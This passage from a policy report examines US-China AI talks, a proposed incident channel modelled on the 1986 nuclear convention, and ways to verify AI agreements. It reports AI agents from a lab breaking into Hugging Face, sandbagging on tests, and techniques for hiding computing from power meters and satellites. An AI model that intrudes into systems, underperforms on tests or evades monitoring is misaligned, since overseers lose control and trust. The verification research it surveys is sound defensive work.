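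No Chinese official appears to have confirmed Bessent's version by 21 November. The leaders may have agreed to what he described, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military promise. Even if his account is accurate, a promise that only one side has described is weaker than the 2024 joint statement, although the promise covers far more weapons.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC summit of Pacific economies that people had to be "very careful" in managing AI's "bad elements". The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him as adding that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and would not allow it. This is compatible with Bessent's account, since two governments can promise to keep officers in charge of their own weapons without creating any global rule. But opposing "anything to control" the technology would rule out a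 joint limit on training runs, and perhaps binding tests before release.

Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" are misleading, because the evidence shows at most that both like the idea of some unspecified safeguard. The phrase comes from Trump's interview with NBC, quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi "agreed that we both have a strong interest" in the subject, and added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He then said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks doesn't use the term.

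It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promise to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the dialogue is so far one topic on a summit agenda, with no staff or working programme.

### How much the official results restrain anyone

| Result | Degree of restraint | Who has described it |
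|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | None; an exchange of views | Both governments |
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Limit on a particular use | Both leaders, jointly |
| Discussion of guardrails around the Beijing summit, May 2026 | None | Bessent |
| AI or Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 | None yet; an exchange of views | Both governments |
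| Incident channel, September 2026 | Incident notification, once it works | Both governments |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | A first step towards shared testing standards | Bessent, as an expectation |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026 | Limit on a particular use | Bessent |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | None that anyone has defined | Trump |

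None of these results slows or stops development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The day after the summit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

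Both limits on use also cover things that the two armed forces have their own reasons to avoid, such as a machine starting a nuclear war on its own, so they don't show whether either government would give up something it wanted. The limits may still be worth having, because they can make each country less afraid that the other will hand such decisions to machines in order to react faster.

### How an incident channel would work

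*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." It adds that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other.

A warning from one country to the other would have to go through several steps. A company notices that something has gone wrong and tells its own government. An official decides whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. A designated office then sends the other country a message with the time of the incident, the systems affected and anything that would help defenders. The office that receives it alerts the companies at risk and sends back questions, and the two offices stay in touch until the danger is over.

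Without a threshold, the official in the middle has no basis for deciding. The American proposal for alerts about threats to national security leaves the judgement to the sender, and a government embarrassed by a failure can easily persuade itself that the failure threatened nobody. With a very low threshold, a serious warning could get lost among trivial ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, most of them harmless.

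A deadline for warning the other government matters because software can spread within hours. China is better prepared to meet one than the United States. Its companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours in most cases, so the Chinese government could often send a warning the same day. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, so the US government might not know about an American accident in time to warn anyone. A deadline would be of little use unless the federal government also required companies to report accidents to it quickly.

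The contact point may be the most urgent of the three. Treasury and trade officials, who don't defend computer networks, have conducted much of the negotiation over AI. An incident channel also needs staff who have standing permission to answer, even when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

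The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows the limits of even a good channel. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's staff didn't discover that their own agents were responsible until 19 July. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington couldn't have sent a warning before then, however strict the rules, because nobody in America knew there was anything to report.

But Beijing could have described the attack and asked whether any American laboratory was running tests that might explain it. Washington could then have asked a handful of companies, and OpenAI might have found its agents several days sooner. A channel designed only for admitting responsibility would leave out such questions. They are particularly useful for AI incidents, since the victim often learns of the attack before the developer learns who caused it.

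Governments would still have reasons to say less than they know. If an AI agent breaks into a system through an unknown software flaw, a rival's intelligence service would learn from a full warning how to do the same. The sender could first share signs that help defenders recognise the attack, then describe the flaw after the software's maker has fixed it. The warning would be less useful for a few days but much easier for a government to approve.

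A government could also abuse the channel by attacking deliberately and then reporting an accident. Anthropic has already accused a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, of using Claude for espionage, and Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. A victim that received an apology through the channel would have to decide whether to believe it. The best protection would be to require the reporting government to help stop the attack and answer questions, because a lying government would find that harder than sending one message.

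### Clause by clause with the nuclear convention

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident settles many of the questions that remain open for the AI channel. Governments adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, so it is possible to negotiate a substantive agreement quickly.

| Clause of the 1986 convention | What it requires | What the AI channel's published terms provide |
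|---|---|---|
| Scope (Article 1) | Applies to accidents at listed kinds of nuclear facility or activity that could release radiation of safety significance to another country | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| Duty to notify (Article 2) | Tell affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith" | A channel for communication, with no stated duty to use it and no deadline |
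| Other accidents (Article 3) | Governments may report them voluntarily | Nothing |
| Role of the IAEA (Article 4) | Pass the news to other countries | No third party |
| Content (Article 5) | Time, place, nature, known or assumed cause, likely development and protective measures, with later updates | Nothing |
| Questions (Article 6) | Answer affected countries promptly, as far as reasonably practicable | Nothing |
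| Contact points (Article 7) | Name authorities and keep contact points available continuously | Nothing |
| Disputes (Article 11) | Consult, then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a country has opted out | Nothing |
| Withdrawal (Article 15) | Takes effect one year after notice | Nothing |

The nuclear convention does not define "forthwith" in hours or "safety significance" as an amount of radiation. This vagueness is tolerable because radiation detectors abroad would probably expose a government that stayed silent. An AI incident may leave no trace that other countries could detect, so the AI channel needs clearer definitions.

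Other clauses would be easy to copy. The two governments could name contact offices, agree on what a message should contain and then send trial messages, all without settling what counts as an incident. The IAEA's role is harder to reproduce because Washington rejects anything that resembles global governance. Without a third party, the agreement would protect only the United States and China, and nobody would have to tell Australia if American AI agents entered an Australian health portal.

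According to the Chinese text on the September summit, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If one country's AI-controlled drone strayed into the other's airspace, officials would have to know whether to use the military arrangement or the AI channel. Having both could be worse than having one, because each office might assume the other had sent the warning.

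These details would fit naturally in the action plan that Trump and Xi agreed to in Shenzhen. Their fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to discuss mainly trade, including $30 billion of tariff cuts in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a joint rule for all its members is unlikely, but that request would not prevent the two leaders from naming contact points.

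### What unofficial talks have contributed

Experts can discuss such details without committing their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best known of these Track 2 meetings, but others began earlier and publish less. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had convened two meetings in Geneva in 2023 between Chinese experts and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere.

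Some of these expert discussions have reached governments. The *Financial Times* cited an unnamed participant who said that the White House and Chinese officials knew about the Geneva meetings. Scientists from the International Dialogues presented their Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. The Tsinghua centre's founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister, and her first American counterpart, John Allen, is a retired general. In December 2020 they published a joint article in the magazine *Noema* on reducing the risks of military AI.

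It is much harder to show that expert talks changed what governments did. The order of events suggests some influence, since experts discussed military AI for five years before the nuclear statement, and the International Dialogues called for agreements on emergencies in Venice in September 2024, two years before the incident channel. But Sullivan, who was in a position to know, attributes the nuclear statement to more than a year of official negotiation. He calls expert talks valuable but says there is no substitute for governments talking directly. An even simpler explanation for the incident channel is that American agents had broken into another company's computers two months before the summit.

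No published agreement between the two governments includes the scientists' red line against AI that improves itself or their demand that large training runs be registered. Officials have adopted the proposals that matched what they already wanted. Expert talks probably made those proposals easier to negotiate by giving each government familiar wording and people to call on the other side, but there is no sign that the talks persuaded either government to accept a limit it disliked.

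Such talks therefore do have some effect, but they are weak evidence of restraint. Signing a commitment may do little to constrain a company, as Zhipu's plan for a self-training model shows.

Critics say the talks are for display, and both sides do benefit from being seen at them. China looks responsible, especially to the poorer countries whose support it wants, and sending professors to a conference takes almost no effort. American companies can show concern about safety without delaying a product. But the companies and Chinese experts met in secret in Geneva, and private talks are harder to dismiss as display because people who want publicity don't usually hold them. Outsiders can't find out, however, whether those talks achieved anything.

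A better test would be to give the experts a task whose result governments could use or reject. They could write a one-page definition of an AI incident, apply it to the cases of 2026 and see whether Chinese and American participants counted the same cases as incidents. If they disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in, officials would learn in advance that the channel was likely to fail in a crisis.

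## Whether an agreement could be checked

Neither government could reliably check today whether the other was keeping to a limit on AI development. Harack, Trager and colleagues think five years of serious effort could make such checks reliable for work done in data centres, but could do little to check AI in weapons (*Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford Martin School, 2025).

### What each side would have to see

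| Degree of restraint | What each side would have to observe | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That the other reports serious incidents promptly and fully | Partial today, because victims and intelligence agencies can contradict a false report |
| Shared testing standards | That the tests really ran, and on the model the company uses or sells | Good for open-weight models; closed ones need secure joint tests |
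| Limits on particular uses | What AI does inside weapons, command centres or public services | Good for public services, very poor for weapons |
| Slower pace | The size and date of every large training run, and that no large data centre is missing from the list | Poor today, perhaps good in five years |
| Moratorium | The same, and that nobody is secretly doing the prohibited research | As for a slower pace, but much worse for small experiments |

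Foreign testers can repeat tests on open-weight models, as American and British institutes have done with Chinese ones. Chinese testers can't do this with the best American models, whose weights are secret. American companies would therefore have to give testers more new access for shared tests than most Chinese companies would.

Limits on weapons are the hardest to check, because an inspector would have to examine software that an army could replace overnight, and would learn how the weapon works by doing so. The promise Bessent described, to involve humans in major military operations, would rest almost entirely on trust.

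### Counting chips and finding data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and delivery, and confirm that it reaches a data centre they monitor. Each country would also declare the chips it already has, and the others would search for any it left out. Nuclear inspectors track uranium in a similar way, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of their methods as a possible model for AI governance.

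New chips would be easier to check than existing ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the memory they need. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, where they could learn how well its manufacturing works. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

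Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

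This method can be used now without permission, but it reveals little beyond a site's location and size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by how much access they need, which helps show what a suspicious government can do alone. Electricity records, for example, usually require help from the other country's power companies. They are also ambiguous, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load too.

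A government could hide its chips from satellites by putting them underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. The seabed is a less likely hiding place because a large training run needs constant repairs by hand, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A secret site on land would also need technicians for repairs, and each of them could become a witness.

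### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues propose a way to do this without showing a rival the model or the code:

1. A device on the chip or on the network cables turns the data it handles into a short string, called a cryptographic commitment. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
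2. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the string, then check whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The same building could host joint tests of dangerous capabilities. One country would submit a model and the other a secret set of questions on a topic such as hacking. Each would learn the score, but neither would see the other's material. The commitment makes it hard to submit a less dangerous model than the one in use. It can't prevent sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Harack and colleagues list this as an open problem.

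Some leading chips already have security features that could produce such commitments. New features would take years to spread, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the US would have to trust Huawei. Devices on the cables look more promising, because the two countries could make them together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think this might take only several months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They warn that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously stress-tested, and they expect cheats to get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

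A power meter outside the operator's control is much simpler, but its readings are a poor measure of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia's A100 chips and found that the energy used per operation varies widely. An operator can do the declared work with little energy, let inspectors assume it needed more, and use the difference for hidden work. In one of their tests, this hid computing equal to 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, a meter reading couldn't rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of declared capacity, because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. That limit fell to as little as 5.9% if inspectors could rerun the declared work and knew how the chips had been operating.

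Power meters are better at showing whether any training is taking place. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day's observation still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. Nobody has tried the method on a real data centre, and other work with the same rhythm would cause false alarms. The method would suit a site whose owner claims only to be answering users' questions. Where some training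 is legal, inspectors would need more intrusive methods to measure how much takes place.

### How large a run could stay hidden

If a government secretly ran a 10 MW data centre, which is about the smallest that satellites detect reliably, the site would hold about 10,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The specifications that Teague and colleagues list imply that each chip can carry out about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. No training run uses chips perfectly, so this estimate assumes 40% of the maximum, a figure that comes from neither paper. The site would then perform 10,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 3.4 × 10²³ a day.

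| Size of training run (operations) | 1,000 chips (about 1 MW) | 10,000 chips (about 10 MW) | 100,000 chips (100 to 150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Going by Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the 10 MW site could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 17 days, GPT-5 in about six months and Grok 4 in four years.

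Whether anyone could check a limit on pace depends mainly on where governments set it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A secret 10 MW site would need eight years to exceed that limit. The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban runs above 10²⁴, which a site with as much cooling equipment as a hospital could exceed in a month. A limit near 10²⁶ would be fairly safe against one small site, but the modest compute used to train Kimi K2.5 suggests that a dangerous model may eventually need much less than that.

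The example is too reassuring in other ways. A government could connect ten such sites, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread over several places will work almost as well as training in one. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a determined government might hide even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty.

A declared data centre may be an easier place to cheat than a secret one. If the 5.9% limit for A100s also held for H100s, a declared centre with 100,000 chips might hide as much computing as 5,900 chips running at full speed, compared with 4,000 for the secret 10 MW site. Real operators may not be able to reach that limit, but it means that searching for secret buildings isn't enough.

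### Evaluators, whistle-blowers and surprise inspections

Inspectors can notice things that meters don't record. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes how embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed could work under a treaty. An international body would send full-time auditors to the main laboratories, where they could read code, examine experiments and question staff. The idea has a precedent, since the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

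A willing company could admit evaluators within months. They would see almost everything a rival wants to know, including unreleased models, which makes a foreign evaluator much harder to accept than a domestic one. But evaluators whom an American company chose and paid would do little to reassure Beijing. As a compromise, each country might staff its own teams and let the other veto individual members. Scher also suggests AI tools that read a laboratory's code and report only violations, though a clever developer might fool them. None of these measures would catch a company that moves the forbidden work to a building the evaluators don't know about.

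Whistle-blowers might reveal such a building. Scher points to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for the informant's family. Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programmes simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A programme that accepts only reports of violations need not expose much else. The main legal problem is that anyone who tells foreigners about a secret state project risks an espionage charge, so both governments would have to make such reports lawful in advance.

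*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is optimistic that informants would report violations, arguing that governments would sign such a treaty only if people were already widely worried about AI. That is plausible for the thousands who build and run a large data centre, but less so for a small team selected for its loyalty. Once AI systems do most of the research, very few people may be left to report it.

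A tip is useful only if someone can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. A similar clause for AI might deter cheating, but governments may decide that a formal accusation would do them more harm than good, especially when the evidence comes from a spy they want to protect.

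### Which safety work rivals can share

American and Chinese scientists already do some safety research together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers. Each government has to judge how much of this work it can allow without helping its rival.

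Bucknall and colleagues look for four dangers in joint work. It could make AI more capable everywhere, give the rival a particular advantage, reveal secrets about something else (such as the defences of a power grid), or allow sabotage. They conclude that verification methods and written protocols are safer to share than computing infrastructure and tests of AI models.

Their reasons are mostly convincing. A method for proving how much compute a company used doesn't improve the company's model. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mainly records what both sides already know. But people can use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. Testing is risky because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. Testers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and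 developers later built that instruction into some products.

The tests both governments need most, on hacking and biological weapons, are also the most sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with harmless subjects such as false or biased content. The two countries could practise this way, but they would learn little about a possible disaster. The neutral data centre is meant to avoid this problem by letting them exchange results while keeping their methods secret.

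Even work on verification carries risks, because a rival could help build a monitoring device and leave a hidden flaw in it that lets its own laboratories cheat. Bucknall and colleagues recommend designing such equipment in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. Still, American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear tests, and their work helped the arms control talks.

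### Algorithms, spies and a frozen lead

Counting chips can't stop researchers from finding better methods. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need big, visible training runs to learn which ones matter. Scher would also restrict some of the research. Probably tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, which is few enough to monitor, but AI systems that did the same work would be much easier to copy and hide.

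Open weights are a more serious gap, because anyone who downloads a model can skip the expensive part of training. The strictest treaty draft forbids further training above 10²³ operations, but by the arithmetic above, 100 chips in a container could do that much in a month. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability from this kind of further training. The best response is to limit publication. Nobody can publish a model's weights in secret, so an agreement to delay the release of dangerous open models would be one of the easiest to check, though it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

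Inspection also creates opportunities for spying, since visitors to a data centre could learn about its equipment and security. Even a sensor can reveal too much. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered the design of an AI model from the magnetic field around a chip. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make checks credible without exposing secrets. Governments could also borrow from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with approved cameras of limited resolution. These are reasonable answers to spying by inspectors but weaker ones to hacking, because a neutral data centre holding both countries' best models would be a very attractive target. The two governments could reduce that risk by checking models only after a delay, when they are no longer the most advanced.

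China also has reason to refuse because a freeze could make its disadvantage permanent. Epoch AI attributes to China only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count, or under 6%, though some of the companies it names may be Chinese too. If both countries stopped adding chips today, inspectors would in effect be preserving the American lead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would do little to ease Chinese suspicions, since it notes that the United States may not need an agreement if strong export controls and good security preserve its lead.

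A common ceiling on training runs would restrict the leader first. By Epoch AI's estimates, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would still let Moonshot train a model with 17 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, but it would prevent xAI from repeating Grok 4, which used five times the limit. Beijing might accept those terms, but Americans who fear Chinese ambitions would object. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute quoted by Roussel and colleagues, has already cited Alibaba's $53 billion investment plan as a reason for the US not to pause alone.

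Washington could also offer chips in return for inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers use its chips, it could replace some of its blanket bans with narrower rules. China would get more computing power, and American companies would get more customers. Such a deal could speed up Chinese AI, so it would fit into a slowdown only if both countries also accepted a ceiling.

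The support shared by authors in both countries is mainly for general principles. At the International Dialogues, Chinese and Western scientists jointly backed registration of large training runs, research on verification, and red lines that others can check. The detailed designs come almost entirely from the West, and the Harack, Baker and Bucknall papers list no authors from Chinese institutions. Beijing is unlikely to trust monitoring equipment that only Westerners have designed. Chinese and American engineers could start developing it together before any treaty exists, since Bucknall and colleagues consider this work among the safest research to share.
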